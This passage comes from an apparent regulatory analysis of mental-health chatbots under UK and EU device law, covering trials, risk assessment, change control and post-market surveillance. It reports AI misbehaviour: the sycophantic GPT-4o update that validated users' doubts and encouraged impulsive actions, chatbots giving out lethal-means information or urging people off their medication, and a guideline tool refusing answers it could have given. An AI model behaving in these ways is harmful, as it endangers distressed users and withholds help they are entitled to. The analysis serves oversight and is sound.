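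The software records list the requirements, design, tests, known faults and versions. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it. A language model has no lines of code for recognising someone who is planning suicide, so the company can only test for that ability and record the result. The records are still useful because they might show, for example, that the company last tested its crisis replies on an older model.

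Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer identifies a hazard, works out how it could lead to harm, estimates the probability and severity of that harm, adds controls and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a therapy app agrees with a user who believes her medication is poisoning her. She stops taking it, relapses and ends up in hospital. The harm is severe, but nobody knows how often the app would agree with her. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that a manufacturer in this position may have to rank the risk by severity alone. Many bad replies to someone with depression could contribute to a death, so most faults would fall into the top severity category. The assessor would then have trouble telling common dangers from rare ones.

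In usability tests, the manufacturer watches typical users try the product. For a supportive chatbot, these tests could show whether people find the emergency number and understand that no clinician is reading their messages. They are less informative about what happens after a month of use. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) notes that the main usability standard does not fully address people's tendency to trust an AI system too much. In one pilot project, monitoring at two hospitals found a pattern of over-reliance among clinicians at one of them, and tiredness, time pressure and distraction contributed to it. Someone using a therapy app alone at night is probably just as tired and has less training to notice a mistake.

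The clinical evaluation assesses the evidence for a specified group of patients and a specified use. The manufacturer gathers its own trials and any relevant published studies, and argues that the benefits outweigh the risks for those patients. If an app is for adults with moderate depression but its only trial enrolled students with mild stress, an assessor can object. An assessor cannot compare trial participants with intended patients in this way for a general-purpose assistant, because its developer has not said who the patients are.

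### What trials have found

The evidence for a therapy app could look like the trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on simulated therapy dialogues. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled 210 adults with self-reported, clinically significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. The researchers gave 106 of them immediate access and put 104 on an eight-week waiting list. After four weeks, scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting group, a difference of 3.5 points. Symptoms in the Therabot group were still lower at eight weeks.

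Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among Therabot users. This is not the difference between the groups, because people on the waiting list also improved without the chatbot. Their improvement was more than 40% as large as the users'.

A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) calls for one trial with an active comparison group and another against the same amount of in-person therapy.

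Staff also supervised the chatbot during the trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. About 100 participants used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each, so there was roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes one of the researchers, Nicholas Jacobson, as hoping that generative AI can help the many people outside in-person care, but they would often use a chatbot without staff supervision.

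An assessor should ask about staff interventions as well as injuries. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a study of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, cites the Therabot trial as having no adverse events. That may be correct, but perhaps only because staff stepped in. In the student study, therapists could monitor the conversations and would have been alerted to harmful content, though none occurred.

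A newer trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), compared a therapy app with a general-purpose assistant. It assigned 44 people to ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more than the no-chatbot group on the PHQ-9, a depression scale. The effect sizes were 0.47 for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale, and the two did not differ significantly on any measure.

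This does not establish that the two are equally good. The trial was a pilot, too small to detect modest differences, and only 39% of the ChatMind group completed every session, against 62% of the ChatGPT group. It also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a product built for therapy must help more than one that was not.

The trial also shows what validating a general-purpose assistant would require. The researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, three times a week for at least ten minutes. They therefore specified a population, a purpose and an amount of use, which OpenAI does not. An assessor could judge ChatGPT for that use, but could conclude little from the results about someone who consults it all night during a psychotic episode.

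Pooled results are uncertain. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of the two kinds of chatbot. Chatbots built on language models had an average effect of 0.41 on depression, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so the data are compatible with anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit. Older chatbots that follow fixed rules had a smaller effect, 0.27, with a much narrower interval. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost none on anxiety across eight. A manufacturer that claims to treat both conditions would need separate evidence for each.

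Companies have also produced evidence, though its usefulness to an assessor varies. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked at Slingshot AI, followed 305 adults who used a chatbot built for mental health between May and September 2025. Without a comparison group, they could not separate the chatbot's effect from the kind of improvement seen on Therabot's waiting list. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared generative and rule-based versions of Woebot in 160 people who did not know which they had. This design was better for finding out what generative AI adds, but the trial lasted only two weeks. According to a second-hand account, Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), Limbic, the maker of the certified assessment chatbot, ran a trial with 227 participants in which its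 AI outperformed licensed therapists at delivering cognitive behavioural therapy. Each participant had a single session, so the trial could assess technique but not recovery.

### The people whom trials leave out

Researchers often exclude the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot from late 2025, excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was receiving psychotherapy. Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders from their meta-analysis.

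Such exclusions make sense in an early trial, because nobody should test an unproven chatbot on someone in crisis. But copying them into an app's intended purpose would not keep suicidal thoughts out of its conversations. *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* followed people taking a smartphone course of cognitive behavioural therapy for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Over three months, nearly half had thoughts about death or suicide, although none made a plan or an attempt. Statistical models predicted only modestly well who would have such thoughts. The rate may be lower in other conditions, but an assessor should expect every therapy app to have suicidal users and should ask how it replies to them.

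### Tests with invented conversations

Developers can test a chatbot's replies without putting patients at risk by writing the users' messages themselves, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 test on difficult mental-health conversations. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so an assessor could not mark a chatbot against an agreed set of right answers. In August 2025, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. It later reported reliability above 95%, by its own measure, on a set of difficult long conversations.

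Failures can be hard to find because each message may look harmless on its own. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites evaluations in which therapy chatbots gave out information about lethal means without recognising that the user was suicidal. A filter that checks one message at a time could miss this, since the sign of danger may have come several messages earlier. The paper also cites case reports of chatbots encouraging people to come off psychiatric medication abruptly.

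Writing thousands of such conversations by hand is slow, so developers use language models to play the users and sometimes to grade the replies. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that was tested on artificial users but also assessed by clinical experts. The experts matter because a model that judges another's output may share its errors and biases, and so confirm them instead of catching them. The MHRA's pilot met this problem with 4,000 artificial radiology reports. A model that is too agreeable might, for instance, give high marks to a reply that goes along with a delusion.

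Even a perfect test score leaves a good deal of uncertainty. In the first round of the MHRA's sandbox tests, the company AutoMedica tested SmartGuideline, which uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer clinicians' questions from official British guidance and cites its sources. The MHRA reported that SmartGuideline gave no seriously misleading answers in 333 tests, while an ordinary GPT model gave six in 80. In a later test with 436 questions, SmartGuideline made nothing up, while the ordinary model made things up 23 times.

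If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This is because a system with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing them all. Applied to the earlier example of an app with ten million users and 500 million conversations a year, the rule gives these results:

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a year at that rate |
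|---|---|---|
| 333 | 0.9% | 4.5 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5,000 |

The table is optimistic because the rule assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. A company might get close to a fair sample for a therapy app with a fixed course, but nobody could say what one would contain for a general-purpose assistant.

SmartGuideline's safety also had a drawback. In 35 of the 333 tests, it responded that it lacked the information to answer, although that information was available to it. A clinician can look the answer up elsewhere, but someone in distress may take a refusal as rejection. Retrieval works best for questions with a documented answer, such as what side effects an antidepressant has, and is less helpful when a user says that his family would be better off without him.

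The workshop participants who discussed these results suggested sorting uses of language models into three risk zones. They put "patient engagement" in the safest zone and uses where errors could be severe in the most dangerous. A supportive chatbot could belong in either of these zones, depending on the user's next message.

### Differences between the laboratory and real use

The second round of sandbox tests included TORTUS, a tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its maker had self-certified it as a Class I device. In MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company reports that, without safety mechanisms, 56% of simulated notes and 39% of real ones contained material beyond the tool's intended purpose, such as content that could influence a diagnosis. With the safety mechanisms on, the figure for real notes fell to 20%.

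Of the two mechanisms, the one that removed invented content worked in both settings. The other, which blocked instructions meant to push the tool outside its purpose, performed well against the company's simulated attacks but had no significant effect in practice, because clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the tool. The MHRA concludes that a manufacturer can prepare for rare attacks and miss ordinary variation in how people use the tool. For a therapy app, that variation includes jokes about dying, messages typed while drunk and people who mention a plan to harm themselves only after twenty minutes on another subject. Some users may also press the app for forbidden answers more often than clinicians do, so it would need testing against both manipulation and ordinary variation.

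The other product in that part of the sandbox was closer to a wellbeing chatbot. Numan, which provides weight-loss treatment online, has an AI health coach called Nu that it regards as a wellbeing product. At a workshop, Numan presented four versions of Nu, ranging from one that gives general lifestyle advice to one that remembers the user and interprets blood tests. Participants thought that features that pose little risk on their own could together make Nu more like a medical device. An assessor should therefore test a chatbot as a whole. Memory and a warm manner may each seem harmless, but together they could make a lonely user more dependent. The workshop discussed only Nu's regulatory status, and nobody measured how safe its replies were.

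A short scripted conversation is a poor test for dependence and delusions, which build up over weeks. Longer trials are feasible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to the companion app Replika or to word games for 21 days and tracked their loneliness, self-esteem and social health. A regulator could ask makers of companion apps for a similar trial. But three weeks of data from volunteers who chat because a researcher asked them to would still be a poor guide to the effects on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. A rare reaction such as psychosis might also not occur during the trial.

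### Models that the manufacturer rents

Many app makers have no access to the internals of the model they depend on. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a typical example. The researchers built their therapy chatbot by giving the version of Microsoft Copilot that was public in October 2023 written instructions based on textbooks and expert advice. They controlled those instructions and when participants had access, but they did not own the model.

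Under IEC 62304, a device's manufacturer has to analyse software of unknown provenance, such as a language model built by another developer. Onitiu and colleagues argue that manufacturers need more documentation from the model's developer to do this properly. A therapy company may not know what text the model was trained on, how its developer rewarded it for pleasing users, or whether the company's own test questions were in the training data. If they were, a good score might reflect memorised answers more than judgement.

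The model can also do things that the manufacturer never tested. The MHRA describes language models that use general knowledge to answer questions beyond the material their manufacturers have validated. An app validated for breathing exercises might answer a question about lithium doses, perhaps correctly, with no evidence in the technical file to support the answer.

An assessor can still check whether the manufacturer has tested the whole app, put its own filters around the model and obtained a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice of changes. The manufacturer could also keep the version fixed by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though having a copy of the model would not explain why it gives a particular reply. These measures do not settle what should happen to the certificate if the model changes.

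### Working backwards to an intended purpose

In risk management, the manufacturer usually fixes the intended use first and derives the risks from it. Onitiu and colleagues call this "forward-walking" and think it is the wrong way to start for language models. They give the example of a model that helps GPs look for lung cancer on X-rays. If a doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess instead and the model complies, the device has a use that nobody assessed.

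One proposal is for manufacturers to establish what the model can do before choosing a use they can justify. The manufacturer would first find out which questions the model can handle, how users need to phrase them and where it meets a clinical need. It would then record the trade-offs, since a control that reduces one risk may create another, as SmartGuideline's refusals did. Finally, it would plan for the errors that no control removes and that will recur once many people use the product.

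For a therapy app, this might mean letting volunteers talk freely to a prototype while clinicians watch. The company would probably find that people ask about medication, divorce and hearing voices as well as the planned exercises. It could then decide whether the app should answer each kind of question, decline it or pass the user to a person, and test that behaviour before settling the intended purpose. The stated purpose would then match what the product does better than one written before anyone had used it.

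A company could also abuse this approach by learning how badly its app handled suicidal users and then excluding them from the intended purpose, although they would go on using it. An assessor would have to insist that the risk file cover them as foreseeable misuse. The proposal also does not solve the problem of general-purpose assistants. Onitiu and colleagues confine it to models adapted for medicine, where the list of uses is long but finite. A company could not derive a single intended purpose by working backwards from everything ChatGPT can do.

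### The comparison with drugs and psychotherapy

Someone who favours approving chatbots can reply that regulators accept evidence from samples for other treatments. They approve drugs after trials in a small fraction of the eventual patients, and some rare side effects emerge only after years of sales. Antidepressant trials have often excluded suicidal people. Psychotherapy seems an even closer comparison, because no two sessions are the same and nobody tests every sentence a therapist might say, yet NICE recommends it on the basis of trials.

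This reply is convincing about benefits. A trial that randomly assigns enough adults with moderate depression to an app or a fair alternative can estimate the app's average effect, even though every conversation differs and no trial can test them all.

Pre-market assessment works less well for rare harms. A manufacturer can check that every tablet has the same composition, so a drug trial mainly has to sample patients. A chatbot trial also has to sample conversations, which are far more numerous. Therapists vary in what they say, but they are trained and supervised, and each sees a limited number of patients. A therapist who handles delusions badly may harm a few dozen people, whereas the same weakness in a model is present in every conversation it has.

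Human performance is a fairer standard than perfection. Clinicians in the MHRA's sandbox admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription, and experts there proposed judging AI errors by frequency and severity, relative to current practice. An assessor could likewise ask whether a therapy app misses suicidal intent more often than a trained helpline worker. That would be more useful than another trial comparing an app with a waiting list, and researchers could use recorded or invented conversations to avoid putting patients at risk.

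The analogy with drugs also depends on conditions that a general-purpose assistant does not meet. A regulator approves a drug for a named illness, at a stated dose, with a list of people who should not take it. A therapy app can have similar limits, and a good trial can then support its use within them. OpenAI could set such limits for a separate depression programme and run a trial of it, but that trial would not validate the rest of ChatGPT.

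## What happens to an approval when the model changes

An assessor certifies a chatbot on evidence about one version, which the developer may replace within weeks. Under device law, the manufacturer records each change, works out how it affects risk and performance, and decides whether it is significant. Only significant changes have to go back to the notified or approved body before release.

Much therefore depends on the judgement of the company that wants to release the update. For a Class I device, which in Great Britain can include an app that treats depression, the company makes that judgement alone.

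### How a manufacturer decides that a change is significant

Under Annex IX of the EU MDR, makers of the highest-risk devices need the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most devices in Classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality management system and checks a sample of technical files. These manufacturers must tell the notified body if they plan substantial changes to the quality management system or the range of devices it covers. Their contracts with the notified body must also address changes to a device's design and intended use.

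Annex VI, which governs device identification numbers, is more specific about software. A manufacturer must assign a new device identifier if a change affects the software's original performance, its safety, its intended use or how people interpret its data. Such changes include new or modified algorithms, architecture and user interfaces. Bug fixes, security patches and efficiency improvements count as minor. MDCG 2020-3, the EU guidance for devices with older certificates, uses similar criteria and also counts a new diagnostic or therapeutic feature as a significant change.

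For changes to an approved device, Great Britain still relies on the annexes of the old EU directives and on guidance that the Notified Body Operations Group (NBOG) wrote long before large language models existed. The MHRA says this framework is fragmented and dated, that many manufacturers turn to the newer EU guidance instead, and that approved bodies are still working out how to apply the principles to AI. Companies therefore tend to decide with their approved body, case by case, whether a model change affects the approval.

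The MHRA has drafted a flowchart for assessing changes to AI devices, which it tested with experts in February 2026. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a manufacturer first considers whether the change alters the device's intended purpose, then what has changed in the product or model, and then the likely impact and the right regulatory response. Participants agreed that extending a device from adults to children would probably be a significant change, and most thought the same of a switch from professional to lay users. They did not think the size of a technical change was a good guide to its significance. For example, if a clinic stopped having a therapist review a chatbot's suggestions, the risk could rise even though the software had not changed.

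### Four changes to a therapy app

Neither regime has detailed rules for changes to a chatbot, so the table applies the general criteria to an example: the eight-week therapy app for adults with moderate depression, assuming it has a certificate from a notified body.

| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| New model weights, the learned numbers that determine the replies | Significant, because the algorithm is different |
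| New system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not see | Minor if it rewords an exercise, significant if it changes what the app does |
| New safety filter | Depends on testing, because the filter is one of the app's risk controls |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Usually significant, as a new feature |

New weights are the clearest case of a model change, but there is some disagreement about whether they require reassessment. Most participants in the MHRA workshop expected that switching to another version of the underlying model would. But according to the MHRA, NHS England, which is developing a tool that summarises patients' notes, found that a new model could be a major or a minor change, depending on whether it came from the same family and whether it reasoned differently.

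The same participants thought that refinements to a prompt were likely to carry less risk. That is reasonable when the change makes the explanation of a breathing exercise clearer. But adding one sentence that tells the model to estimate the severity of the user's depression would give the app a diagnostic function, and probably put it in a higher class.

A stricter safety filter can interfere with other filters. The maker of TORTUS, the note-taking tool in the MHRA's sandbox, found in simulated tests that its filter against manipulation slightly weakened the benefit of its filter against invented content. The effect did not appear in real consultations, according to the MHRA case study. In a therapy app, a new filter might also cut off useful conversations. The manufacturer would need to retest the whole app, not just the filter.

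Adding memory to an app could change both its risk and its class. If the app stores a user's moods only to avoid repeating questions, its purpose and class may stay the same. If it uses them to assess the user's depression and adjust the treatment, Rule 22 could put it in Class III in the EU.

Small changes can also add up. The workshop participants strongly agreed that manufacturers should track the combined effect, but nobody could say at what point a series of minor updates makes a new product.

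### What a change plan contains

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the assessor approves the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without seeking approval for each one. The National Commission has proposed authorising certain changes in advance, with the same aim.

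IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of changes lists each planned change, the reason for it and its limits, and whether it will reach all users or only some.
- The change plan sets out the test data, the methods, the pass marks, the way the manufacturer will release the update and what it will tell users.
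- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

All the planned changes must stay within the original intended purpose. The pass marks should be quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and the manufacturer must have a way to block the release of any update that misses them. A revised plan will probably need new approval, since otherwise the manufacturer could lower the pass marks.

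For the therapy app, a plan might allow new wording for the exercises as long as the app does not become more likely to agree with a user's delusions. Because a language model's replies vary, the manufacturer has to compare how often each version does this. Suppose the certified version agrees with a delusion in 2% of test conversations and an update doubles the rate to 4%. With 100 conversations per version, the manufacturer would usually miss the difference. It would need about 1,100 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A company can generate that many test conversations cheaply, but clinicians would still have to check the grading.

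If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the previous version, five updates could take the rate from 2% to 7% without any of them failing. A sound plan would compare each update with the version that the assessor originally approved. The IMDRF text suggests a similar comparison, between the software with each change and the software with none.

Under a change plan, the assessor approves the tests in advance but does not see the results before each release. The assessor therefore relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and stop any update that fails, even if a launch date is close.

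### Where change plans have legal force

The United States is furthest ahead on change plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* explains that a 2022 statute explicitly authorised the FDA to accept them, although the agency had already let companies include them in applications. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024).

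Britain has moved more slowly. The MHRA published joint principles with the American and Canadian regulators in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023). In *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), it announced that it would put these plans into law, at first on a voluntary basis. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, published in May, would do this. A plan would be optional, form part of the technical documentation and need an approved body's approval (Abreo, *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations*, 2026). The draft also ties the plans closely to the rules on version identifiers, which should make it easier to establish which version a patient was using.

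In *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), Latham & Watkins expected ministers to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and the rules to take effect in June 2027. Until then, the MHRA encourages British manufacturers to write change plans, but these plans have no formal status in the UK MDR.

The MHRA notes that the draft provisions do not apply to Class I devices, which could exclude many chatbots. The agency said in 2024 that the reformed rules would move many AI products out of Class I, but Latham & Watkins read the draft as generally leaving software there. If that reading is right, the maker of a typical British therapy app would have no approved change plan and no assessor to consult, and could keep judging its own updates.

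The EU MDR has no provision for such plans. The European Commission's proposed revision would add them, but it is not yet law. A plan approved only in Great Britain would therefore not authorise an update in Northern Ireland. A company with an American plan may have an easier route into Great Britain, because the draft regulations would let it rely on its FDA authorisation. MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) says an approved body would check whether any change plan was appropriate. Latham & Watkins expect this route to open in 2028.

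### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

From August 2028, a therapy app that needs a notified body will also have to comply with the EU AI Act's rule on changes. Under Article 3, a change made after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment for any such change.

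Article 43 also contains an exception that resembles a change plan. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Most chatbots do not learn this way. The developer trains a new version and then releases it. Their makers would have to rely on Article 3's definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes that the provider had not foreseen or planned. It is unclear how precise the planning must be. An assessor could hardly test a plan that said only that the provider would move to better models as they appear.

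The two EU laws also use different criteria for assessing changes. Replacing the model could be a significant change to the device even if the intended purpose stays the same, while a change to the automatic logs might matter more under the AI Act. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that the extra time given to manufacturers does not remove the need to comply with both laws.

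### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how a model can become worse for people in distress while its test results look good. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. ChatGPT was not a medical device, so no device regulator had to approve any of these updates.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

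| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

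The new version was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The cause was how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been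 limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers about suicide and health. A small group of users tried the new version, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this research part of the release process.

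OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and user ratings were good. It also planned early trials with volunteers in some cases, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

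### Whether a change plan would have stopped the release

If ChatGPT had been a medical device with an approved change plan that used the tests OpenAI was running in April 2025, that month's update would have passed. To stop the update, the plan would have needed a measure of sycophancy, a pass mark set beforehand, and a rule that failure blocked the release.

An assessor could reasonably have asked for a sycophancy test. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. A therapy app has an obvious need for tests of whether the chatbot agrees with a delusion or encourages someone to stop their medication. A general-purpose assistant can fail in so many ways that an assessor could easily have approved a plan that left sycophancy out. After April 2025 everyone would include it, but the next harmful change may be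 something else.

The plan's limits might have helped even without the right test. If the plan had allowed retraining on newer data but not a new reward signal, OpenAI would have had to return to the assessor. An alert assessor might have recognised that rewarding approval could produce flattery, but would have seen the same encouraging results that persuaded OpenAI.

IMDRF's preference for quantitative pass marks could have made things worse here, because the only warning came from testers who could not quantify their concern. A good plan for a supportive chatbot would keep the numerical tests and let a clinician halt a release for stated reasons. A short delay to an update usually does little harm, though some companies would resist giving one person's judgement that much weight.

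A plan could also have slowed the release. OpenAI expanded the sycophantic update from the first users to all of them in about a day and recognised the problem two days later. If it had stopped at 1% of users for those two days, the update would have reached about five million weekly users instead of 500 million.

### When the supplier changes the model

OpenAI controlled its own model, but a small company that uses another company's model in its therapy app may face changes it did not choose. Companies in the MHRA's sandbox observed that a supplier's model can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update (the MHRA programme report). If the supplier changed the model without notice, the manufacturer might not know at first that its app differed from the version the assessor had certified.

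The manufacturer can rent a fixed version of the model, run the same test conversations every day and look for a shift in the results. If the supplier announces a new version, the manufacturer can stay on the old one until it has tested the new one and, if necessary, obtained approval.

A manufacturer can keep using the approved model only while the supplier offers it. Suppose the supplier gives six months' notice that it will retire the model. If the manufacturer needs three months to test a replacement and the notified body then needs five to review it, the app will have no approved model for two months. The manufacturer would have to suspend the app, perhaps halfway through some users' treatment, or run it on an unapproved model.

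A change plan would be most useful to a small company when it has to replace its underlying model, but participants in the MHRA workshop thought most such changes would fall outside one. A plan could perhaps allow a replacement that passed a much longer set of tests. The company could also have two models assessed at the outset, or keep its own copy of an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw. Participants also discussed falling back to a version without AI. A therapy app could do this better than most products by offering its eight-week course as fixed lessons.

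Article 25 of the AI Act gives the app maker some help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, with an exception for some open-source suppliers. The article does not mention notice before a model is retired, so a small company would have to negotiate for that with a much larger supplier.

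### When reassessment delays a safety fix

Strict control of changes can also keep people on a worse version. By OpenAI's own standard, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 handled difficult mental-health conversations far better than the version before it. If an assessor had taken six months to approve that update, users in crisis would have spent those months with the weaker model. The MHRA warns that, without clearer rules, manufacturers may submit even limited updates for full review, slowing improvements.

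The GPT-4o case involved two urgent fixes, which device law would have treated differently. If ChatGPT had been a device, restoring the previous version would have been easier to justify, because an assessor would already have approved that version. The overnight change to the system prompt was new. It removed much of the harm within hours, which suggests that a careless prompt change could cause as much harm just as quickly.

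Article 10 of the EU MDR requires a manufacturer to take immediate corrective action if a device does not comply, which can mean correcting, disabling or withdrawing it. But a correction may itself be a significant change. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted clearer guidance on when a bug fix or corrective action goes beyond routine maintenance. They also noted that change plans cover expected updates and are not generally meant for responding to failures, although a plan should say when the manufacturer will return to an earlier version.

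A sensible rule would let a manufacturer restore an approved version immediately and tell the assessor afterwards. The rule could also let the manufacturer immediately add a filter or prompt that responds to a documented danger, as long as the assessor reviewed the change within a few days and could reverse it. The exception would need to be narrow, because almost any update can be presented as a safety improvement.

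## What surveillance after release would detect

Some harms are too rare or too slow to show up in tests. Device law relies on post-market surveillance to find them once people are using the product. Finding them is difficult with a chatbot because the user may be the only person who knows about the conversation.

### What manufacturers must report

Great Britain's current surveillance rules, set by *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, took effect on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows Articles 83 to 89 of the EU MDR. BSI, a British approved body, says the British rules broadly mirror the EU's.

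In both systems, the manufacturer must have a plan to collect complaints, user feedback and information about incidents, and must use what it learns to correct the device. It must also report every serious incident to the regulator. In Great Britain, an incident can be a malfunction, a side effect that harms someone's health, or a design or instructions that prevent people from using the device safely. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in anyone's health or a serious public health threat.

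The words "might have led" extend reporting to near misses. If a therapy app encourages a user's plan to overdose and a friend intervenes, the manufacturer must report the incident even though nobody was injured. MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* adds that the manufacturer need only suspect that its device contributed, that a problem found in its own testing can be reportable, and that the manufacturer should report if in doubt. RegDesk describes EU guidance as equally strict about doubtful cases.

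The deadlines for incidents run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of them.

| Duty | Great Britain | EU and Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Report a serious public health threat | 2 days | 2 days |
| Report a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | 10 days |
| Report any other serious incident | 15 days | 15 days |
| Periodic report, Class I | Within 3 years, then at least every 3 years | Updated when necessary |
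| Periodic report, Class IIa | At least every 2 years | At least every 2 years |
| Periodic report, Classes IIb and III | At least every year | At least every year |

The periodic report for Class IIa and above must describe the device's users and estimate their number. In Great Britain, it goes to the approved body. A Class I manufacturer writes a simpler report, which the MHRA sees only if it asks. In Class I, the eight-week therapy app for depression could be on sale in London for three years before its maker had to write its first report, and the maker might have replaced the underlying model several times by then.

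A manufacturer that reads its users' conversations will find, and have to report, more incidents than one that waits for complaints. In the earlier example of an app with ten million users and 5,000 harmful replies a year, the manufacturer would have to file about 14 reports a day if each reply might have led to serious harm. The British regulations let it agree with the regulator to send periodic summaries of similar incidents once it has found the cause or taken corrective action. The regulations require manufacturers to collect information proactively, but they don't specify how many conversations a chatbot's maker should review.

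Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents, including incidents too minor to report individually. They judge the rise against the frequency they expected, which should come partly from trials. But MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) cites a review in which only 26% of trials of these technologies reported adverse events in their main results. Without that information, a manufacturer may have little basis for estimating the expected frequency.

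### Whether psychological harm counts

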